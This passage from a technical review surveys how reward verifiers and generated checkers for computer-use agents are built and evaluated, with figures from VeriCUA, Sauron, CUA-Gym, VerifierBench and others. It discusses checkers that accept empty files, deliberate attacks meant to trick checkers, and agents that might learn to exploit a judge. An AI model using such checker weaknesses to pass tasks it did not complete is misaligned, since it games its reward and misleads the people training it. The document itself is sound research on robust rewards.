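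The gap is largest on ScienceBoard, where only 40 of the 169 attempts succeeded. A verifier that rejected everything would have been right 76.3% of the time, almost as often as the generated checker. Of the attempts the generated checker accepted, only about half had succeeded, compared with 77% for Google's VeriCUA. Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to scripts that looked for state in the wrong place. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of inspecting the app, because the generated checker also lacked a second checker for each requirement and couldn't abstain.

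The accuracy, false-positive rate and recall in the table count every abstention as a rejection. This can't add false positives, but it lowers recall whenever the verifier abstains on a real success. On OSWorld, the agent succeeded 160 times and Google's VeriCUA accepted 114 of those attempts. The published percentages imply that about 42 of the other 46 were abstentions and only about 4 were rejections. Recall was therefore about 71% over all successes, but about 97% when abstentions are excluded.

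During training, a trainer can count the verifier's abstentions as failures or leave them out. Take the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, and suppose the verifier recognises one success and abstains on the other. If the abstention counts as a failure, the second success gets an advantage of −0.38 and training discourages it. If the trainer leaves it out, the recognised success gets +2.45, each failure gets −0.41, and the second success has no effect. But leaving out abstentions also shifts training towards tasks whose results the verifier can read. Sun, Yu and colleagues didn't train an agent, so they have no evidence on which approach works better.

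Longer tasks make abstention more likely because a single UNKNOWN hard requirement prevents a success verdict. If a successful attempt had five hard requirements and the verifier could confirm each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would confirm all five only 77% of the time. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that recall falls as the number of hard requirements grows.

Running the verifier more than once recovers some of these cases. The researchers keep a verdict if any pass reaches one, and abstain if two passes reach opposite verdicts. On a set of mostly difficult AndroidWorld attempts, three passes combined this way agreed with the reference labels 80.9% of the time. Adding a fourth pass with access to screenshots and image files raised agreement to 87.0%, with only two successes wrongly rejected. A majority vote that counted abstentions as failures wrongly rejected about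 20.

A single pass costs about 39,000 tokens and takes 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated checker.

### What code adds to a verifier that can't click

Sun, Yu and colleagues also ran their verifier on AndroidWorld with GUI inspection alone. Adding code that reads files and databases had a large effect:

| Tools | Recall | Decided | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
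| GUI inspection only | 57.6% | 45% | 3 of 41 |
| GUI inspection and code | 87.9% | 82% | 3 of 41 |

In a paired comparison, every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an app's stored data. The recall figures correspond to an increase from 19 to 29 of 33 successes detected, with no extra false positives. This is a substantial gain, though the sample is small.

VAGEN gained much less from its code tools, but it can also reach hidden state by clicking through menus. Google's VeriCUA can take a screenshot or read the list of elements on the screen, but it never clicks, so without code it can check only what the agent left visible.

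### Checking the judge's own claims

An attested source doesn't help if the judge misreports what it contains. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this. Its verifier, Sauron, judges personal-assistant tasks, such as updating a savings report, rather than GUI episodes. Sauron's investigator model must name the source for each claim it makes. If the claim is that the savings goal is $20,000, software retrieves the stored goal and compares the two numbers. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call checks it, given only the claim and the source. Claims that fail this check can't support a verdict. Sauron doesn't abstain, so a requirement it can't resolve within its budget counts as unmet.

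The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of records. In each pair, one record contained a planted fault, such as a claim about something the agent never did, and the other was a clean control. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls. Gandalf, another judge that can inspect the final state, caught 74% with 7% false alarms when also given the full record of the agent's actions. In pairs where the planted fault was a claim that contradicted the final state, Gandalf flagged the clean controls more often than the faulty records, so giving a judge both the state and the record doesn't guarantee that it will compare them.

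The check on claims explains only a small part of Sauron's accuracy. Removing it lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%, whereas removing access to the record of actions lowered F1 by 0.15. In a separate test on 2,586 requirements, Sauron's verdicts differed from those of human judges 65 times, and 62 of these differences were about how to read the requirement. Stricter rules for evidence can't fix that kind of error, which also caused most of IRA's remaining mistakes. The planted faults also don't show how well Sauron would judge an agent that had learned to exploit it during training.

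A related rule keeps the agent from influencing the requirements it is judged against. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which judges command-line tasks, the model that writes the final requirements is given the instruction but never the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to whatever it managed to do. As in Google's VeriCUA, a log of the agent's actions can't be used to prove anything about the files it left behind. On 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, this verifier ranked a successful attempt first 30 times, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model to score the records. The verifier benefited from ties, since a tie for first place counted if any of the tied attempts had succeeded.

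### Training the judge to choose its checks

A judge can use rules to exclude weak evidence, but it still has to work out where to find something stronger. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell how useful a check is until it has been run, because the instruction doesn't show where the evidence is or whether a probe can reach it. This would explain why, in their tests, larger untrained judges, including GPT-5.4, did no better on average than an untrained judge with 4 billion parameters.

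Their system divides the work between two models. The Judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If that doesn't settle the verdict, it sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, a GUI agent that looks for the missing evidence and returns screenshots with an updated status for each check. The Judge can call the Probe twice, for up to 15 steps each time. The researchers train only the Judge and keep the Probe fixed, so they can attribute any change in the results to the Judge's decisions.

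For example, one task was to disable Presenter Console, a feature of LibreOffice Impress. An untrained judge's instruction to the Probe was to confirm that the feature was off, and the Probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. The trained Judge's instruction also gave the setting's location, under Tools → Options, and the Probe found it in two steps.

Training has two stages. First, the Judge learns to imitate about 1,270 verification records from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, all of which ended in the correct verdict. It then practises on new OSWorld attempts and receives a reward for each verdict, with the benchmark's scripts providing the correct answers:

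| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when probing is worthwhile. Suppose the Judge would be right with probability *p* if it stopped now, and with probability *q* if it probed. Ignoring unresolved verdicts, stopping earns 1.7*p* − 0.7 on average and probing earns *q* − 0.3, so probing pays only if

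*q* > 1.7*p* − 0.4

If the Judge has a 60% chance of being right without probing, using the Probe is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 62%, but at 80% the Probe has to raise it to 96%. Above about 82%, even a perfect Probe isn't worth using. The reward therefore trains the Judge to skip some probes that would have caught errors. When the trained Judge later supplied rewards for an agent, it requested a probe in only about 4% of cases.

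### One attempt for each final state

GRPO could train the Judge by comparing several verifications of the same episode, but they would all need to start from the same state. An agent can make eight attempts at a task because the researchers can reset the machine to the same starting point. A verifier starts from whatever state the agent left behind, and Wang and colleagues argue that they can't reproduce this state faithfully during training. Repeating the agent's clicks may lead to a different result. Two states can look identical in screenshots but differ in an unsaved edit. The first verification may also change the machine before the second one starts.

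They therefore verify each final state once and compare the result with verifications of other episodes in the same batch:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for one verification, *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the rewards across the batch, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO except that the group contains different final states. If four verifications earn rewards of +1.0, +0.7, −0.7 and −0.3, their advantages are about +1.18, +0.75, −1.25 and −0.68.

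However, the formula ignores how hard each episode was to judge. A correct verdict on an obvious failure gets as much credit as one on a difficult case, provided both used the Probe or neither did. This noise should average out over many batches, but the Judge's training never includes two different checks of the same final state.

The limit of one attempt is partly due to the time and storage that snapshots require. For AndroidWorld, Sun, Yu and colleagues saved a snapshot of the phone at the end of each episode and could restore it in about fifteen seconds, which let them run several verifications from the same state. Cui and colleagues found that snapshots of virtual machines took too much time and storage for routine use. Grouped verification may therefore be feasible on emulated phones, even if it remains impractical for large-scale desktop training.

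### How much the training helps

Wang and colleagues tested their judges on 414 attempts from OSWorld, 100 from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, and 100 from WebArena-Verified, a web benchmark. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the benchmarks' scripts:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with two examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.72% |
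| 4B model, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.58% |
| 4B model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.08% |
| 1B model, untrained | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.51% |
| 1B model, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.62% |

The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge beat GPT-5.4 by 5.36 points on average, even though GPT-5.4 had two example sets of checks in its prompt. The trained Judge also used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens, depending on the benchmark. These figures exclude the Judges' own tokens, but those should also be cheaper with a small model that runs locally.

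Most of the small Judge's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the phone benchmark, MobileWorld, where it was 11 points ahead, largely because GPT-5.4 did poorly. On OSWorld the two judges scored almost the same, and the small Judge's main advantage was its lower cost.

The trained 1B Judge beat every untrained judge on average, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, the model it learned from. The untrained version was right on only 40.5% of the web attempts, worse than a coin toss, so some of its 21-point improvement probably came from learning to give usable verdicts at all.

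The Judge had trained only on OSWorld's desktop tasks, so the phone and web results test whether its strategy transfers to other environments. Training added 4 percentage points on phones and 1.25 on the web for the 4B model, and 17 and 22 points for the 1B model. Training on desktop tasks seems to help on phones and the web, but the evidence is weak for the 4B model, the better of the two. Even after training, the 4B Judge disagreed with the scripts on more than a third of the web attempts.

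On OSWorld, imitation accounted for more of the gain than reinforcement learning. It raised the 4B Judge's agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.0%. The test attempts were new, but the Judge had been trained on 280 OSWorld tasks and may have benefited from learning where to find the evidence for some of them.

Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Probe with a 4-billion-parameter one left agreement at about 82%. ProRe, by contrast, did worse with a weak evaluator agent than with no probing. A small model may be enough for the Probe when the checks specify the right menu, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

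The tests left out unstable episodes, which are some of the hardest cases a verifier has to judge during real training. Wang and colleagues replayed every candidate attempt six times and kept only those that produced the same outcome each time and nearly identical final screens. This let them give each verifier a fresh copy of the final state.

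## Language models that write the checker for a synthesized task

Once a language model has written a checker for a task, judging another attempt takes almost no compute. The model usually invents the task as well, so it can choose tasks whose results a program can read. But tens of thousands of checkers are too many for people to read, so each project needs an automatic way to find the faulty ones.

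### From an idea to a tested task

Most pipelines follow similar steps, though the order varies. For the export task, they might look like this:

1. A model writes the instruction, which is to export the presentation to the Desktop as res.png.
2. It writes a set-up script that creates the presentation and opens it in Impress.
3. It writes the checker, and often a second script that produces a correct res.png without clicking through any menus.
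4. Software runs the scripts on a virtual machine and returns any errors to the model, which revises its code.
5. An agent attempts the finished task several times, and the pipeline discards or repairs tasks with suspicious results.

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly direct version of this process. Its model receives a user's role, such as a teacher designing lecture slides, along with a skill to exercise and some files. The model writes the instruction, the correct output files and the checker together. A sandbox runs the code immediately, and the model revises it until it runs and passes quality checks. Common checks go into a shared library for reuse. The pipeline produced tens of thousands of tasks.

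A checker can run without crashing and still give the wrong verdict. To find such cases, Xue and colleagues have an agent attempt the tasks and calculate two pass rates, one from the checker and one from a separate reward model. People then inspect a sample of the tasks where the two rates differ widely. This method can't reveal errors that the checker and the reward model share. It can also miss tasks where the rates match but the verdicts differ, for example when each accepts four of eight attempts but not the same four.

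The model may also reproduce tasks from a benchmark it saw during its own training, which would inflate the agent's later score on that benchmark. The pipeline therefore removes tasks whose instruction, set-up or success conditions overlap with existing benchmarks.

### Why two tests are not enough

*UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's report on a GUI agent of the same name, gives a minimum standard that every checker must meet:

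*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*_ref) = 1

Here *R* is the checker, *E*₀ is the starting state, and *E*_ref is a reference state in which the task is complete. The first condition catches checkers that accept everything and tasks that are already complete at the start. The second catches checkers that reject everything, for instance because they look in the wrong folder.

A checker can meet both conditions and still be badly wrong about other states. Here are two simple checkers for the export task:

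| State of the Desktop | Correct verdict | Checker A: res.png exists | Checker B: pixels match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No res.png (starting state) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct export (reference state) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty image called res.png | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Correct export at another resolution | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Both checkers pass the two tests, but each is wrong about one of the other states. A better checker would open the image, scale it to the size of the reference and allow small differences. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference to allow, and the two tests don't help with that.

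The reference state can be wrong too. Suppose the model misreads the instruction as requiring res.png to show the last slide instead of the first. If both the reference solution and the checker contain this error, both conditions hold, but the checker rejects every correct attempt.

*UI-Mate* therefore adds a second round of tests, designed independently of the first round. The pipeline splits the checker's verdict into a separate result for each requirement, then creates two more kinds of finished state. A "hard negative", which the checker must reject, is a successful state with a plausible mistake added, such as a res.png that shows the wrong slide. An "alternative positive", which the checker must accept, completes the task in another legitimate way, such as an export at another resolution. These tests could reveal the faults in both checkers in the table.

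Trial runs by agents then reveal problems that the tests didn't cover. An application may store a valid result in an unexpected form, or a setting may be lost when the machine starts up. The pipeline can repair the set-up, reference state or checker, and can rewrite an ambiguous instruction. Every repaired task must pass all the tests again. This is a much stronger standard than the two conditions alone, but it still depends on a model generating the right counterexamples.

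### Separating the solution from the checker

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent shared mistakes by using different agents to build the task's states and write its checker. A Generator builds the starting state on one virtual machine and the finished state on another. A Discriminator writes the checker and can read the instruction and inspect the state of both machines, but it can't open the Generator's scripts or working folder. The researchers argue that if one agent does both jobs, its checker tends to repeat the solution script's steps instead of testing whether the task is complete.

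This barrier lets the Discriminator see the finished state but not how the Generator reached it. If the Generator exported the wrong slide, the Discriminator might detect the conflict with the instruction, or it might treat the wrong slide as the expected answer. Both agents also read the same guide to each application, which includes recommended scoring code, so a mistake in the guide can mislead both.

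CUA-Gym accepts a task only if both of the Generator's scripts run without errors, the checker scores the starting state 0 and the finished state 1, and the checker contains no patterns from a list of forbidden shortcuts. CUA-Gym scans the code for checkers that return success without inspecting anything, or that award points for a file's existence without examining its contents.

The scan would reject checker A, which only looks for res.png. It might not reject a checker that also requires the file to be non-empty, even though that checker would still accept an image of the wrong slide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier and the scan can't rule out checks that are too loose.

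The two agents have up to five rounds to satisfy the conditions. The researchers discard tasks that still fail, saying that most of them have ambiguous or impossible instructions.

Two filters follow. In the first, several models from different families review each task and vote on whether to keep it. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the remaining tasks, and both the checker and a judge that sees the final screenshot score each attempt. If the checker's and judge's average scores differ too much, the task goes back to the Discriminator. The pipeline drops the task if two revisions don't resolve the disagreement.

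The vote removed about 3,100 tasks. The trial runs removed another 1,278 that the model could never solve or that were too easy. Together, the filters rejected about 12% of the tasks that had passed all five conditions, leaving 32,112. Meeting the conditions therefore did not guarantee that a task was usable, although some of the rejected tasks had problems unrelated to their checkers.

Lv, Liu and colleagues test their tasks differently in *SCALECUA* (2026). Their task-writing system, VeriGen, has three agents. The "proposer" writes the task and its checking program. The "judger" reads both for ambiguous wording or faulty logic. The "checker" works through the task on a live machine to see whether the goal is reachable and whether the checking program gives the right verdict. If the judger or the checker finds a problem, the task goes back for another round.

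The live run is useful because the agent reaches the result by operating the software. A script that creates res.png directly may produce a file slightly different from the one Impress exports, and a checker tested only on the script's file may reject Impress's. But one successful run tests only one way of completing the task.

### Giving the checker reliable access

A checker also has to look in the place where an application keeps its data. Google's VeriCUA used generated checkers for comparison, and these often failed because they looked in the wrong place. A model that has to work out the location again for every task has many chances to get it wrong.

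Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *OpenComputer* by writing the access code once per application. For each of 33 desktop applications, a model writes a set of "endpoints", small commands that each return one part of the application's state in a standard format. One endpoint might list the browser's bookmarks, and another might return the formula in a spreadsheet cell. The endpoints use whatever interface is most reliable for that application, such as a database, a debugging port or the saved file.

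Each application has about 18 endpoints on average, and each of the 1,000 tasks combines about seven checks. A faulty endpoint can affect every task that uses it, but repairing it also corrects all of those tasks.

Reusable endpoints could lead the model to write only tasks that are easy to check. To avoid this, the model first proposes realistic goals without conditioning on the list of endpoints. It then looks for endpoints that can check those goals and writes any missing ones if the application exposes the necessary state. Seventeen tasks had at least one criterion that no program could check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visually connects two boxes. Wei and colleagues left these tasks out of the benchmark.

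The reward is the fraction of checks that pass. Some checks can pass before the agent does anything. In one example, the agent must arrange a piano solo for four instruments, and the checks include whether the original score still exists and whether it still has four measures. These checks help catch damage, but they give an idle agent a reward above zero, which would violate CUA-Gym's conditions. This matters little under GRPO, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages.

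### Repairing checkers with real attempts

The endpoints go through their own tests before use. To find errors these tests miss, Wei and colleagues create about 15 fairly easy tasks for each application and have a strong agent attempt them. They save the final state of each attempt, then compare the checker's verdict on every criterion with a model judge's. When the two disagree, a further step determines which was wrong. If the checker was wrong, a model may edit its code and documentation, but not the task, the expected result or the saved state.

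One of these tasks was to import three images into darktable, a photo editor, tag them and give them star ratings. The agent completed it, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed, all of them about tags. The checking code searched for tag names in a database called library.db, while darktable stored them in data.db. The query failed because the table didn't exist in library.db, and the checker treated the error as missing tags. After the repair, all ten criteria passed.

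This error would have been easier to find if the checker had reported that it couldn't read the data. Google's VeriCUA abstains in that case, but most generated checkers can only accept or reject.

In a larger test with 450 simple tasks, the checker and the judge disagreed on 159. The researchers attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checker, so at least 17% of the tasks had a checker error. The repair process fixed 68 of the 76, 47 of them in the first round.

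The process can't find an error when the checker and the judge agree on the wrong verdict. If it attributes the judge's error to the checker, it may rewrite correct code to match the wrong verdict.

### Building websites that a checker can read

Live websites are harder to check than desktop applications because researchers usually can't access their databases. They are also difficult to reset, and an agent practising on them could affect real users. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) avoid these problems in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. A coding agent uses screenshots of a real site to build a working copy with its own database and a Python interface for querying it. Building and debugging a copy and generating its tasks take about 83 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

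For each task, a model writes a validation program that uses this interface. One task on a copied apartment site is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum price of the first one. The validation program runs the same search directly, which confirms that the task has an answer. The result, a listing called Reed-Hill Apartments, becomes part of the check on the agent's answer. The researchers generated 7,400 tasks on 149 sites this way.

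CUA-Gym takes a similar approach with 94 imitation web applications. Each one gives programs direct access to its data, and the checker can get a list of everything that changed during an attempt, which makes checking much easier. But the imitations leave out login procedures, network delays and rare server failures, so an agent trained on them gets little practice with these difficulties of real websites.

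### Longer tasks from smaller ones

Long tasks are hard to check because they have more intermediate results and more ways to succeed. Several projects therefore build them from shorter tasks that already have checkers. Lv and colleagues group related tasks that the agent can already solve and combine their instructions and checkers into a harder task. When the agent fails a task, VeriGen finds the first step where the agent made a mistake and splits the task into easier ones, each with its own starting state and checker. This process turned a trained agent's attempts into a refined set of tasks for reinforcement learning. VeriGen produced more than 24,000 tasks with checkers and nearly 3,000 high-quality tasks for reinforcement learning.

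*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG, divides long tasks into phases that depend on each other. Each phase ends in a state that a program can verify, and the pipeline starts the next phase from that saved state. This lets the researchers test the phases separately before the agent attempts the whole task. They produced about 40,000 tasks and audited them against reference outcomes and trial runs. Some instructions omit necessary information, so the agent has to ask a simulated user, but the checker still evaluates only what the agent finally did on the machine.

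In *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts tasks from instructional videos and breaks them into smaller, reusable operations, such as applying a filter to a table. Each operation has a description of the state it requires and how to verify its result. To create a new task, the model selects compatible operations and merges their descriptions into one starting state and one checker. The model is prompted to make the checker cover every result specified in the instruction and to add no other conditions. The first rule addresses false positives and the second addresses false negatives, although the model may not follow them perfectly.

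### Deciding whether the agent or the checker failed

A checker may reject an attempt even when the agent isn't at fault. CUA-Master has a model examine the failed checks, the trajectory and the environment, then attribute the failure to the agent, the environment or the verifier, or mark the cause as unclear. If the model attributes the failure to the agent, it also identifies the first wrong step. The pipeline then restores a snapshot from before that step and lets the agent continue with a hint that describes the problem but not the solution.

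This process saves a lot of work on long tasks. On tasks with 40 operations across three applications, 49.8% of runs succeeded with it, compared with 14.6% when restarting from the beginning. These figures don't show how accurate the checker is, because the checker determines which runs count as successful.

Repeated attempts can also make a loose checker more harmful. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts. If the agent cannot complete the task and makes five independent attempts, the checker has a 23% chance of accepting at least one. The process then stops and keeps that attempt as a success. The model's diagnosis offers little protection here, because the checker has reported no failure to diagnose.

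### How often the checkers agree with people

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between generated checkers and a model judge on desktop tasks. They asked people to judge attempts at 120 tasks, then gave the checkers and the judge the same list of criteria for each one:

| Verifier | Agreement on whole tasks | Agreement on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Generated checkers | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
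| Model judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The judge often missed small errors, such as text in one spreadsheet cell that should have been split between two. It also struggled when the important output had scrolled out of view in a terminal window.

The checkers' advantage depends heavily on the repairs. Before the repairs, they agreed with people on 85.2% of the same tasks, only about six points more than the judge. The comparison also favours the checkers because the tasks exclude criteria that programs can't check reliably, and because the judge could look at screenshots but couldn't query the machine. A judge such as IRA or VAGEN might have done better.

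The recreated websites had less reliable checkers. Four graduate students with a computer science background reviewed a sample of the tasks and found that 90% were possible to complete but only 76% had a correct checker. The most common problem was that resetting a site filled its database with new random data while the checker still expected the old answer. Chae and colleagues found that running the validation program again can detect and fix this. The sample contained only about 30 different tasks, so the true share of correct checkers could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%.

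### Checkers that accept nothing

A larger test suggests that models are much better at writing checkers that reject bad solutions than checkers that accept good ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checker for each of 222 tasks. The tasks cover calls to software tools, changes to the state of simulated services, and fixes to program code, but none involves operating a GUI.

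The researchers tested the checkers on 4,993 solutions that the models never saw. Of these, 1,566 were valid, including many alternatives to the reference solution. The invalid ones included ordinary mistakes and 798 deliberate attempts to trick a checker. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
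| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. A low rate of accepted attacks can therefore be misleading. On the tasks that involve state changes, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted no attacks, but they accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

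In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers did so. The figures imply that its other checkers wrongly rejected only about 3% of valid solutions, though many of the valid alternatives differed from the reference only cosmetically.

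So the usual failure is a checker that doesn't work at all, which the second condition in *UI-Mate* would catch. The models in VerifierBench had no reference solution to test against, whereas CUA-Gym and *UI-Mate* require the checker to accept one, so VerifierBench probably overstates how often the finished checkers in these pipelines reject valid solutions. On tasks that involve changes of state, the models' checkers accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average. VerifierBench may also be harder here because many of those checkers had to replay the agent's actions to see the result, while a GUI checker can usually inspect the machine's final state directly.

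### Why a model's own tests miss the problem

The models in VerifierBench could test their checkers on solutions they wrote themselves. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers from GPT-6-astra to see why these tests hadn't helped. Each checker contained a condition that the task didn't require. For example, one used a list of keywords to find three office products in an order. The list didn't include headphones, so the checker found only two products and rejected all nine valid solutions.

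For eight of the 16 checkers, the model had tested only solutions that satisfied the unnecessary condition. A checker and its tests can share a misreading of the export task in the same way. If the model wrongly requires res.png to have a certain resolution, it will probably use that resolution in its own test too. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

For the other eight, the model submitted its checker without ever seeing it accept a complete valid solution. In one banking task, the checker's list of permitted operations left out a harmless request for the customer's dispute history. The model's test solution didn't include this request either. The test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code, and the mistake remained in the checker.

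More reasoning didn't solve the problem. At high effort, GPT-6-astra's overall score hardly changed, and it often used all 20 of its allowed runs on exploration. It did so before writing any checker on 30 of 32 customer-service tasks with one agent framework and 20 of 32 with another.

Yin and colleagues suggest testing each condition twice, once by changing something the instruction leaves open and once by breaking something it requires. They haven't measured whether this helps, but it closely resembles the alternative positives and hard negatives in *UI-Mate*.

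### What faulty checkers do to training

A checker that rejects everything wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything false, because every advantage is zero. Trial runs can also expose tasks with such checkers. Lv and colleagues measure how often the agent passes each task before training and drop tasks with a pass rate outside a range such as 10% to 90%. This removes most checkers that accept or reject everything, along with tasks that are too easy or too hard.

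A checker that rejects only some valid solutions is more likely to get through the filter. Suppose the agent exports the right slide in every attempt, but only half of its exports have the resolution that checker B requires. Checker B passes 50% of the attempts, so the task appears moderately difficult, whereas a correct checker would pass all of them and the filter would remove the task.

SCALECUA's sampling method makes this worse, because it chooses tasks according to the weight

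*w* = exp(−(*p* − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

where *p* is a running estimate of the agent's pass rate. The weight is highest at exactly 50%, so the agent would practise this task more often than one it passes 20% or 80% of the time. It would also learn something from it, namely to prefer one resolution for no good reason.

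## Combining a program's verdict with a judge's

Checkers and judges tend to make different errors, so using both could remove some of them. The number removed depends on the rule that combines the two verdicts into one reward.

### Four rules

Let *c* be the checker's verdict and *j* the judge's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

| Rule | Reward | If the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (both must accept) | *c* × *j* | The attempt earns 0 |
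| Either may accept | max(*c*, *j*) | The attempt earns 1 |
| Weighted sum | *wc* + (1 − *w*)*j* | The attempt earns *w* or 1 − *w* |
| Program output as evidence | *G*(*T*, *S*_traj, *d*) | The judge decides |

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. In the last rule, *d* is what the program found, such as a list of changed records, and the judge *G* reads *d* along with the instruction and the trajectory.

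A gate also works with graded scores. If the judge gives a slide's design 0.7, the attempt earns 0.7 when res.png is on the Desktop and 0 when it isn't. IRA's average of conditions is a weighted sum with equal weights, although a single model scores every condition.

### A worked example

In the AndroidWorld test by Sun, Yu and colleagues, 33 attempts succeeded and 41 failed. The screenshot judge accepted 23 of the successes and 6 of the failures, and the generated checker accepted 28 of the successes and 8 of the failures. The researchers didn't combine the two verdicts, but these rates are enough to estimate the combined result if the errors were independent.

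A gate that accepts only when both verifiers do would have a recall of 0.697 × 0.848 = 0.591 and a false-positive rate of 0.146 × 0.195 = 0.029. A rule that accepts when either verifier does would miss a success only when both miss it, so its recall would be 1 − 0.303 × 0.152 = 0.954. Its false-positive rate would be 1 − 0.854 × 0.805 = 0.313.

| Verifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall minus false-positive rate |
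|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 69.7% | 14.6% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Checker | 84.8% | 19.5% | 78% | 0.65 |
| Gate | 59.1% | 2.9% | 94% | 0.56 |
| Either | 95.4% | 31.3% | 71% | 0.64 |

The published false-positive rates, 15.4% for the judge and 16.9% for the checker, would give 2.6% for the gate and 29.7% for "either". The values in the last column would then be 0.54, 0.68, 0.57 and 0.66, and their ranking would not change.

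The gate has by far the best precision, but it rejects 41% of the successes. By the measure in the last column, it is hardly better than the judge and clearly worse than the checker. It saves some computing because the judge runs only on the 36 attempts the checker accepted.

### How verdict errors weaken the training signal

The last column is the Youden index, *J*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, explains that *J* scales the signal an agent learns from. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the share of successes that the verifier rejects. A failed attempt then earns ρ⁺ on average and a successful one earns 1 − ρ⁻. With *s* = 1 for a success and *s* = 0 for a failure, both cases fit one formula:

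average reward = ρ⁺ + *Js*, where *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a share *p* of the attempts succeed, the group's mean reward is about ρ⁺ + *Jp*. Subtracting this mean, as GRPO does, cancels ρ⁺ and leaves *J*(*s* − *p*), so a verifier with *J* = 0.55 gives 55% of a perfect verifier's signal. At *J* = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 they push the agent towards failure.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the comparison between rules. After this step, the signal depends on the correlation between the reward and the true outcome:

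correlation = *J* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

A perfect verifier has a correlation of 1. With the AndroidWorld rates, independent errors and large groups, the rules compare as follows:

| Attempts that succeed | Judge | Checker | Gate | Either | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.45 | **0.61** | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 | **0.73** |
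| 90% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.34 | **0.61** | 0.53 |

The gate is best on hard tasks. When one attempt in ten succeeds, about two thirds of the checker's acceptances are false, compared with 30% of the gate's. On easy tasks, the gate rejects too many successes, and accepting either verdict works better. The equal-weight sum is best on tasks of medium difficulty and second best on hard and easy ones, because it distinguishes one acceptance from two.

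So a gate makes the most sense early in training or on tasks the agent rarely completes. A trainer could also choose the rule for each task based on the agent's recent pass rate, though that rate would itself come from the verifier.

### Small weights can have large effects

Giving the judge a small weight offers only limited protection against its errors under GRPO. Suppose the judge has a weight of 0.1 and the checker 0.9, and all eight attempts fail. The checker rejects them all, but the judge wrongly accepts one, so that attempt earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also small, so the attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.

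When the checker gives every attempt in a group the same verdict, the judge alone determines the advantages, however small its weight. This happens most often on very hard tasks. With a gate, the eight rewards in this example would all be zero, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Not dividing by the standard deviation would also keep the judge's influence small.

### When the two make the same mistakes

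A judge and a checker are unlikely to make fully independent errors. In the AndroidWorld test, both used Gemini 3 Flash, and both accepted an attempt that recorded three videos instead of one. In another case, both rejected an attempt even though the app's database confirmed that the agent had put a playback queue in the requested order.

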